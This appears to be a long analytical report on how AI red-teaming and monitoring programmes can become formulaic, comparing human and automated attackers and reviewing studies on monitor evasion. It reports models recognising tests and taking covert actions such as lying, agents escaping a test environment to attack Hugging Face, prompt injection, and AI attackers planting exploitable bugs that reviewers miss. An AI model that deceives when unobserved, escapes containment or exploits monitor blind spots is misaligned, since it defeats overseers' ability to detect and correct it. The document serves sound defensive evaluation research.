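A developer can fit a monitor to a test set without training on it. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a monitor, each of which would catch 70% of attacks in the long run, and scores them all on the same 100 attacks. If the versions miss different attacks by chance, the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. The team picks that version and reports a seven-point improvement that doesn't exist. If the next ten versions are small variations on the winner, they will tend to catch the same attacks it caught by chance, and choosing the best of them will inflate the score further. On 100 fresh attacks, the chosen version would probably score about 70%.

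In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences over 90% of the time. Human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

Tuning is only one possible reason for a gap between results on fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed list may have been too weak from the start, or the adaptive attackers may have tried harder. Repeating the check makes tuning worse but does not make a weak list any weaker. In both cases, a near-perfect score on a fixed list is poor evidence of performance against an attacker who can adapt.

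### Models that recognise the test

Language models can also tell that someone is testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, reports how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. In an experimental training run to improve capabilities, the rate rose from 2.0% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. The run included no safety training, so the rise seems to have been a by-product of capabilities training.

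Recognising a test can change what a model does. In one study, reasoning about being tested caused OpenAI's o3 to take fewer covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule. That complicates the study's main result, that special training greatly reduced covert actions.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
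| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the improvement could come from models noticing the test. If every additional mention of being tested had prevented a covert action, that would explain 2.2 of the 12.6 points by which o3 improved and 4.6 of the 8.4 points by which o4-mini improved. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the contribution could be larger.

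*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how well models tell tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use was between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. If the ratings were normally distributed, that would be a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.7. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

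The trend within families reflects more than time, because Anthropic's score rose from 0.76 for a model in Haiku, its small, cheap line, to 0.89 for an Opus model. The real conversations also complicate the trend. In a separate comparison of six models, which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings, and all the judges found one Claude model's conversations the most like real use.

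Li and colleagues also measured only what models can notice when asked. They treat this as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Some models do mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training.

If testers want to know whether a model misbehaves, the result is useless when the model recognises the test and behaves well. Test recognition matters much less when they want to know whether a monitor catches misbehaviour, because they can insert the misbehaviour themselves, as Apollo did in its pilot with Anthropic.

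A transcript's resemblance to a test might still affect the monitor. Many monitors are language models that read other systems' transcripts, a task close to the one Li and colleagues gave their judges. If a monitor flagged transcripts more readily when they looked like tests, its detection rate would be higher in exercises than in ordinary work. Neither study checked for this.

Scattering a few tests among ordinary work would make recognition less useful. If the best judge in the study set its threshold to recognise half of the tests, it would also mistake about 4% of real conversations for tests. If one conversation in 100 were a test, only about one in ten of the conversations it flagged would be tests. A red team loses this protection if it runs all its attacks in a single week, in a separate copy of the system.

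### When the scope shrinks

A red-teaming programme that needs comparable scores every quarter will tend to keep testing for problems that are easy to score and drop the harder ones. A judge can usually decide whether a classifier blocked a forbidden answer, but it is harder to decide whether a reviewer should have noticed an AI agent gradually exceeding its instructions over a week.

Dropping cases that are hard to grade also makes the results look better. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks in eight categories of misuse and 40% in two others, for an average of 80%. If testers drop the two weak categories because graders can't agree on what counts as a success, the reported average rises to 90% although the monitor hasn't changed. Attackers would then be most likely to succeed in the two categories that testers no longer cover.

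School testing provides some evidence that repeated tests narrow in scope and that people adjust to them. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* analysed individual questions from three US states' mathematics and reading tests. The No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB) required states to test pupils regularly and held schools accountable for the results. The tests predictably emphasised some of the states' learning standards and consistently left out others, so a few standards accounted for a large share of the points.

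Pupils did better on questions about standards that were tested often. Teachers may have spent more time on those standards, but they might also be more basic or easier to learn, so the difference in scores doesn't prove that teaching changed. It does suggest that a score from a predictable test will overstate how much of the whole syllabus pupils know.

### When passing becomes the goal

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described how inspection can turn into ritual. His subject was the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors can't examine everything a hospital or university does, so they increasingly examine its control systems instead, for example by checking that it has a procedure and that somebody has signed the form. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit.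 The audit then reassures regulators and the public, which Power thinks is much of its purpose, without establishing that the work is any good. When something goes wrong anyway, people usually demand more auditing.

Power thinks audits can fail in two ways. An organisation may set up a unit to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which he calls decoupling. Or the audit may change the organisation so much that staff judge their own work by what an auditor can count, which he calls colonisation.

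Either could happen at an AI developer. A liaison team might host the red team, write up its findings and close the resulting tickets, with little effect on the engineers who run the monitor. Or those engineers might come to define a good monitor as one with a low attack success rate and stop asking whether anyone reads its alerts.

Power interprets many cases but doesn't measure how often audits become rituals. His account is also hard to refute, because one can read either a clean audit or a scandal as a sign of ritual. It fits red-teaming imperfectly, since a red team attacks the system itself and a successful attack is harder to explain away than a missing form. The account seems most relevant when a regulator or customer checks only that a red-team report exists.

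In hospital accreditation, outside surveyors check a hospital against published standards. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, describe hospitals trying to pass by putting their most compliant staff on duty during a visit, building friendly relations with surveyors and steering them away from weak areas. The paper also cites the phrase "Accreditation Theater", which resembles the criticism that AI red-teaming is security theater.

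Some people cheat when the stakes are high. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) summarises research on American schools. At the time, a large rise in test scores could earn a California teacher a bonus of up to $25,000, and years of poor scores could force a school's entire staff to reapply for their jobs. The researchers used an algorithm to identify classrooms where cheating was likely. When students in those classrooms sat a closely monitored retest, their scores fell by more than a full grade equivalent. Outsiders could run a similar check in AI oversight by repeating a sample of the tests that a developer says it has passed.

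### When it helps to announce the test

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, shows that keeping a test secret to make people prepare for everything can backfire. He compares a test to police watching for speeding drivers. Drivers who know where the police are slow down there and speed everywhere else. Hiding the police may make drivers slow down everywhere, but drivers may also decide that the risk of a fine is too small to matter and speed on the whole road.

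The same reasoning applies to a team that runs a monitor. Suppose there are *N* kinds of misuse that the monitor should catch, and the red team tests *n* of them in each round. Preparing for one kind costs the team *c*, and failing a test costs it *K*. If the tests are secret, each kind has an *n/N* chance of coming up, so preparing for it is worthwhile only if

c < K × n/N

If the red team announces the list, the monitor team prepares for the *n* kinds on it as long as *c* is less than *K*, and ignores the rest. Announcing the test therefore works better when

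K × n/N < c < K

Preparation must cost more than the expected penalty from a secret test, but less than the penalty for certain failure.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of misuse, the red team tests five of them, and a failed test gives the monitor team eight weeks of extra work. If the red team keeps its choice secret, the expected penalty for neglecting any one kind is a quarter of eight weeks, or two weeks.

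| Cost of preparing for one kind | Kinds prepared if the test is secret | Kinds prepared if it is announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 20 | 5 |
| 3 weeks | 0 | 5 |
| 9 weeks | 0 | 0 |

If preparation takes one week, the team prepares for all 20 kinds when the test is secret. If it takes three weeks, the team would rather risk failing a secret test than prepare, so announcing the test works better because the team then covers five kinds. Running eight secret tests instead of five would raise the expected penalty to 3.2 weeks, and the team would again prepare for all 20 kinds. Raising the penalty above 12 weeks would have the same effect.

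Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated where acting is difficult. In schools, this means telling pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover.

A red team can apply this by testing problems differently depending on how long they take to prepare for. Suppose ten of the 20 kinds take one week each and the other ten take three. With five secret tests spread over all 20, the monitor team would prepare only for the ten one-week kinds. But two secret tests drawn from the one-week kinds would be enough to get all ten covered, since the expected penalty for neglecting one would be 1.6 weeks, more than the week needed to prepare. The red team could then announce tests on three of the three-week kinds, and the monitor team would prepare for 13 kinds in total.

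The simple version of the model used here leaves out some things that matter for AI oversight. It assumes that preparing means getting better at detection, whereas the teachers who cheated found an easier way to pass. It also has no opponent, because nobody sets out to exploit the parts of a syllabus that pupils skipped. An attacker who learned which five kinds of misuse a monitor team had prepared for would try one of the other 15, so the testers and defenders would have to keep the announced list secret.

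Secret tests also tend to become predictable. A red team that tests the same five kinds of misuse in every round in effect reveals them to the monitor team, even if it never publishes a list. If preparation takes little effort, the monitor team will then go from covering 20 kinds to covering only those five, and its score will stay perfect throughout.

### Announced and unannounced hospital inspections

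*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial that directly compared expected and unexpected inspections. Each of the 23 Danish public hospitals in the trial had a date for a visit. Surveyors came to 11 of them as scheduled and to the other 12 about three months early. Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated the hospitals on 113 indicators.

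Across 16,202 ratings, the hospitals fully met the standard 96.0% of the time on surprise visits and 96.5% on announced ones. The rate was an estimated 0.6 percentage points lower on surprise visits, with a 95% interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise visits to find about twice as many problems, a difference of five points, and the interval excludes an effect that large.

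However, an important weakness of the trial was that the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or use them for accreditation, so hospitals that knew the date had little reason to prepare. In Lazear's model, this corresponds to a penalty near zero, which would also lead to no difference. The result is therefore good evidence that surprise adds little when nothing depends on the visit, but much weaker evidence about high-stakes inspections, where people have more reason to behave differently for the inspectors.

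*An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (2012) reports a less clear-cut result from Australia, where twenty healthcare organisations and seven general practices volunteered for shortened inspections with two days' notice. They received broadly similar ratings to those from their last inspection with normal notice, but more of them fell below the accreditation threshold. Inspectors at the short-notice inspections were more critical of clinical items than of administrative ones. This may be because paperwork stays in order between inspections, while good clinical practice takes effort every day.

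But the volunteers weren't randomly assigned, and nobody gave a comparable group a second inspection with normal notice. Some organisations may have got worse since their last inspection, in which case an announced visit would have found the same problems.

Inspections might also improve the work while they last. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller describes a study of unannounced accreditation visits in the United States. It compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22), so the evidence is fairly weak, but the effect would be important if real.

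According to Miller, the reduction didn't seem directly related to the things inspectors focus on, such as hospital-acquired infections, and the researchers thought greater general vigilance might explain it. This is more encouraging for supporters of repeated red-teaming than the letter-search experiments, where practice on one target didn't help people find another. However, the benefit disappeared once the inspectors left. Because staff know about even a surprise inspection as soon as it starts, it may also measure an unusually good week. A red team that wants to know how reviewers normally perform should avoid letting them know a campaign has begun.

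Australia has required short-notice assessment at all its public and private hospitals since July 2023, but Scanlan and colleagues found little research on whether it works and no studies of its effect on safety culture. They plan to follow two Queensland hospitals from a year before their first short-notice assessment until six months after it. Both hospitals belong to the same health service and both will be assessed, so it may be hard to separate the assessment's effect from other changes during that time.

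### What routine is good for

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a predictable check can still be useful. It may get people to do something they would otherwise neglect, and some of the improvement may last.

Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, found a pattern of this kind at a 150-bed private hospital in Abu Dhabi. They tracked 27 quality measures over 48 months, using a sample of 12,000 patient records. In the year before the accreditation survey, 74% of the measures rose significantly. Immediately after the survey, 26% dropped significantly and 7% rose. But performance then held at about 90% for three years, about 20 percentage points above its starting level.

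Critics could point out that the hospital improved mainly while it was preparing for the visit. Devkaran and O'Farrell also report that after the survey, the trend became significantly worse on 48% of the measures and better on only 4%. Some of that change was an unavoidable slowing of improvement rather than a decline. For example, the share of patients whose pain staff reassessed was rising by about seven percentage points a month before the survey and was roughly flat afterwards. Because it started at about 33%, it could not have kept rising that fast for much more than nine months.

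The lasting 20-point gain seems more important than the change in trend, but it comes from one hospital with no comparison group. Other improvements might have happened at the same time. For instance, a project to reduce medication errors began three months before the survey.

The strongest argument for routine checks of AI safeguards is that they catch regressions, which are faults that an update brings back. A fixed test set does this better than a new set each time. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 known attacks before an update and 89 of the same attacks afterwards, missing six that it used to catch and gaining none. If the update made no real difference, all six changes would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. If the testers had used a different 100 attacks each time, the same fall could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19), and the second set might also have been harder.

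A fixed set of attacks also makes results easier to compare over time, because it avoids false trends like those that changing lures can create in phishing tests. A rising score means little, since tuning should make known attacks easier to catch, but if the monitor starts to miss them, something has probably gone wrong.

A routine check can also guarantee a minimum standard, and Lazear's model shows when this is the best available result. A small company that finds broad preparation too expensive might ignore a demanding secret test, but it may fix the ten best-known weaknesses if it knows someone will check them. A published list of minimum requirements would add much less for a leading developer with a large safety team, and unpredictable tests should be more useful in that case.

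### Signs of a formulaic programme

The most direct sign that checks have become formulaic is a widening gap between detection rates for old and fresh attacks, although a wider gap isn't always bad. Suppose the detection rate for old attacks rises from 80% to 95% over a year. If the rate for equally hard fresh attacks rises from 60% to 70%, the monitor has improved on both, even though the gap has grown by five points. If that rate stays at 60%, the repairs haven't carried over to new attacks, and the programme is mostly rehearsing old ones.

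With only 100 fresh attacks per round, chance alone can move the difference between two rounds by 13 or 14 percentage points in either direction. A gap that keeps growing over several rounds is therefore more convincing than a single bad round.

The record of what the programme tests can also show whether its checks have become formulaic. A developer may add browsing, memory or payments to a product while its red team keeps using last year's list of harms. The programme may drop categories soon after they produce bad scores. It is also suspicious if testers find very little in several consecutive rounds and nobody brings in new people or gives the testers more time, because the lack of findings could mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the red team is exhausted.

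If false alarms rise just before each campaign and fall again afterwards, staff may be lowering the monitor's threshold for the test. If reviewers work more slowly during campaigns than between them, they probably know when they are being watched. A developer can check this more directly by mixing planted cases with ordinary ones and asking reviewers, or the monitor model, which are planted. If they can tell, the detection rate on planted cases may not apply to real problems.

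A developer's decisions are harder to fake than its test scores. Over several years of serious testing, some findings should delay a release, force a redesign or lead the developer to withdraw a feature. If every round ends with a list of minor fixes and a launch on the planned date, it is more likely that the launch never depended on the test than that the safeguards were excellent all along.

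## Whether the testers must be human

A steady supply of fresh attacks would help keep a programme from becoming formulaic, but skilled testers are scarce. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

AI attackers could ease the shortage of human testers. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that AI agents give every task the same scrutiny without tiring, and that running many copies of a validated agent adds little cost. They would therefore suit cheap, repeatable tests, provided they find the failures that people would find.

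### Three direct comparisons

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a website where anyone can try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break some other rule. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of its puzzles. Users could type their attempts or write a program to send them, so an "automated" attempt here often came from a script that a person wrote.

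*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text from an outside source, such as a web page, to try to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. Wallace and colleagues gave the model scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked GPT-5.1. The success rates below come from OpenAI's post on the same work, also titled *GPT‑Red* (2026).

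Nasr and colleagues also compared an automated search with the entrants in their human competition on 29 shared scenarios.

| Comparison | People | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues, share of puzzles that users solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues, share of scenarios beaten | 75% (best individual), 100% (everyone together) | 69% |
| Wallace and colleagues, share of scenarios beaten | 13% | 84% |

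The Crucible result is weaker evidence about automation than it seems, partly because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of working, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 4% of the time and a session of 472 about 91% of the time. People who write scripts are probably also more skilled and more determined than those who type a few prompts and leave. Mulla and colleagues also initially labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, which put most of the people who gave up quickly in that group.

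Solving times are also hard to interpret. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes. (Mulla and colleagues call the manual attempts 5.2 times faster, though these medians imply nearly eight times.) But people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes, so automated attackers were left with harder puzzles.

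In the competition, the best individual beat about two more of the 29 scenarios than the automated search did. The participants together beat all 29, but that total combines the results of up to several hundred people, while the search had a single run. Two other people attempted every scenario, and both did worse than the search.

The gap in the GPT-Red comparison is too large to explain this way, though part of it comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it had to write attacks without trying them out. It did much better once it could test attacks on the target and revise them. Wallace and colleagues also compare average success rates, and the average entrant in an open competition may be far weaker than the specialists a developer would hire. There is therefore good evidence that machines now beat ordinary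 testers at reaching a set goal, but little evidence that they beat the best testers.

It isn't obvious how to compare human and automated red-teamers fairly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gave three AI safety experts and several automated methods the same number of queries and graded them all with the same rubric. Equalizing the number of queries removes the effect of volume, but volume is much of what a developer gains from automation. A developer deciding how to spend its money would learn more from a comparison that gave each side the same budget.

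### Finding a failure that nobody specified

In all these comparisons, the attackers had an assigned goal, and a program or judge could check whether they had achieved it. Machines do well under those conditions because they can try an attack, get a score and try again. Open-ended testing also requires someone to recognise that an unexpected behaviour is a problem. OpenAI's testers were not pursuing a listed goal when they heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, and an automated attacker trained to extract forbidden answers would have received no score for finding this. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

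An automated attacker can also learn to raise its score without exposing a real weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues found this with one of their attackers, so a person still has to check what the attacks achieved.

Mulla and colleagues divide the work differently, with machines suited to systematic exploration and people to creative reasoning. Their own solving times don't fit this division well. On one puzzle that they class as systematic exploration, manual solvers took 3.9 minutes and automated solvers took 25.8. It seems better to divide the work by whether somebody has already specified the failure than by whether the task sounds creative.

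Automated attackers have also become better at inventing attacks. In the GPT-4 era, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that they often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. An early version of GPT-Red later found what was then a new class of attack, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. After further training, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. So people are no longer the only ones who invent new attacks, though in this case OpenAI had set the goal.

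In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. The models he tested were little better than chance at judging attack ideas. No one appears to have published a rerun of that test on later models. GPT-Red is later and much stronger, but it had special training and could try its ideas on the target, so its results don't show whether a general-purpose model can now tell a good attack idea from a bad one before trying it.

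People were still finding new weaknesses that summer. METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found several vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that they also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. An automated attacker that only sends attacks to a monitor can't reveal this kind of gap, because all its attacks reach the monitor.

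Whether a human or an AI is the more realistic tester depends on the threat. Human testers are the natural choice for a safeguard against human criminals. An AI attacker may be more realistic for testing a monitor that watches AI agents, since in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Automated attacks practiced in simulation can also work on live systems. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. Skilled people are still useful for testing monitors of AI agents because they can substitute for more capable models that don't exist yet.

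### AI attackers against AI reviewers

The most detailed recent test of automated attack and oversight had no human testers. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), six AI models planted exploitable bugs in real maintenance work on 14 open-source software libraries. Each attacker also had to supply an exploit that triggered its bug. An AI reviewer then received the work without the exploit and had to repair any dangerous defect it found. The attack survived if the exploit still worked after the review, regardless of what the reviewer reported.

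Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the 1,088 valid attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. Only 28 attacks (2.6%) evaded all three models. The results depended heavily on the setting.

| What the attacker worked on | Valid attacks | Survived Sonnet 5 | Survived Opus 4.8 | Survived GPT-6-Sol | Survived all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
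| One change, with the genuine solution to hand | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| A series of 50 to 199 past changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |

A developer that tested its reviewers only on single changes written from a task description would have thought them almost perfect. Part of the difference comes from the amount of harmless work around the attack. Yang and colleagues showed Sonnet 5 the same 143 attacks twice, once with the whole series of changes and once with only the altered changes and those that depended on them. It caught 80% with the whole series and 90% with the shorter version (p = 0.006). Planted cases may therefore overstate the detection rate if testers present them without the harmless work that usually surrounds an attack.

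Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, so the false-positive rates that go with these detection rates are unknown. The attacks also cover only one family of bugs, in two programming languages.

### What the successful reviewers did

Yang and colleagues compared the reviewers' records for attacks they missed and attacks they caught.

| What the reviewer did | Sonnet 5, missed / caught | Opus 4.8, missed / caught | GPT-6-Sol, missed / caught |
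|---|---|---|---|
| Saw none of the planted lines (long series only) | 38% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 36% / 0% |
| Ran no code | 16% / 2% | 43% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Wrote no test input of its own | 60% / 27% | 74% / 65% | 52% / 15% |
| Ran the project's standard tests | 27% / 19% | 14% / 7% | 57% / 33% |

Many misses happened because the reviewer never looked at the relevant lines, much as people searching pictures miss targets they never look at. Opus 4.8 also caught fewer attacks when it only read the code (about 70%) than when it ran code (94%), in tests where the attacker had the genuine solution.

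Writing a new test input was most strongly associated with catching an attack. Running the project's existing tests did not help, and in most cases where a reviewer ran them and still missed the attack, the tests had passed. In one case, all 22 tests passed and Sonnet 5 approved an attack without opening the altered changes. In the coding experiment, many of the people who left a hidden defect in place had likewise made only generic checks.

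These associations don't prove that making a reviewer write tests would improve detection, because a reviewer that already suspects a piece of code is more likely to test it. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to read every changed line and test the changed code themselves, but they haven't tried either remedy. They could do so fairly easily by running the same stored attacks against a reviewer with the new instruction.

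### Combining reviewers

The three reviewers' mistakes were correlated. If they had been independent within each kind of attack, only about four attacks would have survived all three reviewers, based on the rates in the first table. Seven times as many did, so some attacks were hard for every reviewer. The low survival rate against all three therefore doesn't show that a few independent checks would solve the problem.

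Adding a second reviewer still helped. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, well below the 91% it caught overall. Even so, using both would cut the share of attacks missed from about 14% to 4%. Adding another model from the same company helped less in some settings. When attackers had the genuine solution, the two Claude models missed mostly the same attacks, with an agreement score of 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the long series, the agreement between any two reviewers was at most 0.24, so even a second Claude model would have caught some of the attacks the first missed.

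The Claude reviewers approved about four-fifths of the attacks they missed, whereas GPT-6-Sol rejected 79% of those it missed but repaired the wrong code, so the exploit still worked. A team that discarded every rejected change instead of repairing it would have stopped those attacks.

That policy would be less attractive if GPT-6-Sol also rejects a lot of sound work, which would mean that it has a low threshold for rejection as well as, or instead of, high sensitivity. False rejections matter more when several reviewers are combined. If three reviewers, working independently, each wrongly rejected 10% of harmless changes, and any one of them could block a change, together they would block about 27% of harmless changes.

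### People to discover, machines to repeat

The usual proposal combines human and automated testing. People look for new kinds of failure, and an automated attacker produces hundreds of variations of each one they find. The defenders use some of these to make repairs and keep the rest for testing, then rerun the tests whenever the monitor changes. OpenAI intends to keep using GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testing, and Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and that programs explore them.

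Machines seem suited to their share of this work. Yang and colleagues store every valid attack before any review, so each reviewer sees the same attacks, and they can build a new set from recent software changes every quarter. That would give a developer a fixed test set for catching regressions and a regular supply of new attacks. The attacks also take little compute, with a median of tens of thousands of output tokens (fragments of words) each for the long series.

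Direct evidence that combining manual and automated testing works best is weak. The Crucible data don't show it, since users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their puzzles, compared with 76.9% for those who only used automation. This could easily be because people turned to automation after failing by hand, which would leave the combined group with harder puzzles.

A more serious objection is that people and machines may share blind spots. A machine that varies what people have already found will mostly test similar cases, and people choose its goals and scoring. Feffer and colleagues, for example, classify automated methods partly by how each is primed to look for harms. If nobody on the team has thought of a kind of failure, both the human and the automated instructions may omit it.

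Training can narrow the attacks further. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. This suggests using attackers from several companies as well. In CyberDual, Sonnet 5 refused 22% of its chances to attack and Opus 4.8 refused 15%, so a developer relying on either would have lost part of its test. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that almost never refused, produced 13 of the 28 attacks that beat every reviewer. However, it had more chances than any other attacker because Yang and colleagues ran it in two agent programs.

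Strong results against an automated attacker also don't guarantee much against people. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes from the user. Yet AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing the model's cyber safeguards. The two tests used different kinds of attack on different defences, so the results don't conflict, but a developer that ran only the automated test would have learned nothing about the weakness in the cyber safeguards.

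To estimate how many failures testers have missed, an evaluator can have people and machines attack the same system separately, then compare their findings. Suppose people find 20 failures, machines find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The machines found 60% of the failures that people found. If the two searches were independent, the machines' 30 failures would also be about 60% of all failures, which implies a total of about 50. The two lists together contain 38 different failures, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. If people and machines tend to miss the same difficult failures, the real number will be higher, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

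Automation could also weaken the human half of the programme. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement and help testers develop their skills. If machines take over all the routine attacks, new testers may have few chances to learn, and the developer could run short of the experts it was counting on for the difficult work.

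### When to bring people back

Human red-teaming exercises take too long to repeat for every version of a monitor, and the results of a single exercise may be out of date by the time it ends. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were examining it, so their assessment covers the system only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

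A change in a monitor's design is a good reason for a new round of human testing, for instance when the monitor now reads different information or covers a new kind of agent. After a small adjustment, automated tests are probably enough. Human testers should also return briefly after important repairs to try new attacks.

A new model can justify a round of human red-teaming even if the monitor hasn't changed, as Apollo acknowledges in its plan for its campaigns. This matters most when a developer considers its monitoring adequate partly because current models are poor attackers. That argument weakens with each more capable model, and when a model gets new tools or more information about the monitoring.

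Automated tests could provide another trigger. Yang and colleagues propose warning developers when a new attacker's success rate against a deployed reviewer crosses a set threshold. This works only if the tests are large enough. If a monitor catches about 85% of attacks, its measured catch rate can differ by 10 percentage points between two rounds of 100 attacks by chance alone. With 1,000 attacks per round, the figure is about 3 points. Few organisations could pay people to write 1,000 new attacks every quarter, but a machine can generate that many.

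Real incidents should also prompt a round of human testing, because they may reveal a kind of failure that no test covered. METR wants developers to log cases of agents acting against their users' intentions and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Testers could then check whether the monitor would catch the same behaviour in other settings.

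All these triggers depend on somebody noticing a change, so testing on a fixed schedule is also useful to guard against gradual shifts in how people use or attack a system. METR planned a second round of its stress tests within months of the first, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). No study has compared different intervals for AI oversight, so any particular schedule is a guess. A developer could start with two human rounds a year and shorten the interval if people keep finding serious failures that its automated tests missed.

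## How to measure whether a red-team programme improves detection

A detection rate that rises from one red-teaming round to the next is weak evidence that the programme is improving oversight. The rate depends on the attackers, their effort, the monitor and the model it watches, and all of these usually change between rounds.

A change in testers' effort can greatly change the measured miss rate, even when the monitor stays the same. Suppose a monitor has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, and testers count a harmful task as missed if any attempt at it gets through. They will record a miss on 40% of tasks if they make ten attempts per task, and on 92% if they make fifty. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a published comparison with this flaw. One attack method appeared far better than another (89% success against 31%), but it had 392 attempts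 at each request and the other had one.

Errors in judging can also create a false trend. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the results correctly for both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to make different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A developer could see a similar jump after releasing a model with a new writing style.

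A developer can remove some of this uncertainty with little effort by keeping its old monitors and running them on new attacks. Suppose last year's monitor caught 60% of last year's attacks and this year's catches 65% of this year's. If the old monitor catches only 50% of the new attacks, the attacks have become harder, and the new monitor is 15 points better on the same attacks even though the yearly scores rose by only five. The comparison is fair only if testers write the new attacks without trying them on either monitor, because attacks adapted to the new one would make it look worse. Even a fair comparison can't show that red-teaming caused the improvement, because engineers have also had a year to work on the monitor.

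### A trial that could isolate the effect

To separate the effect of red-teaming on detection from other influences, a developer needs a comparison group that receives none. Evaluators could randomly assign review teams, or copies of a monitor, to frequent, occasional or no red-teaming.

Each group needs several copies of the monitor, because a single retrained copy might do well by chance. All copies should get the same engineering time and computing power. Otherwise, the trial would partly measure the value of extra work on the monitor. It's better to assign human reviewers to groups as whole teams, because someone who has just missed a planted case will probably tell their colleagues.

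After the exercises, every group faces the same hidden set of new attacks, written by people who took no part in the exercises. Kaur (2026) recommends in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that independent bodies hold such sets and control access to them. The set should include some kinds of problem that the exercises left out, to show whether any benefit extends beyond familiar ones.

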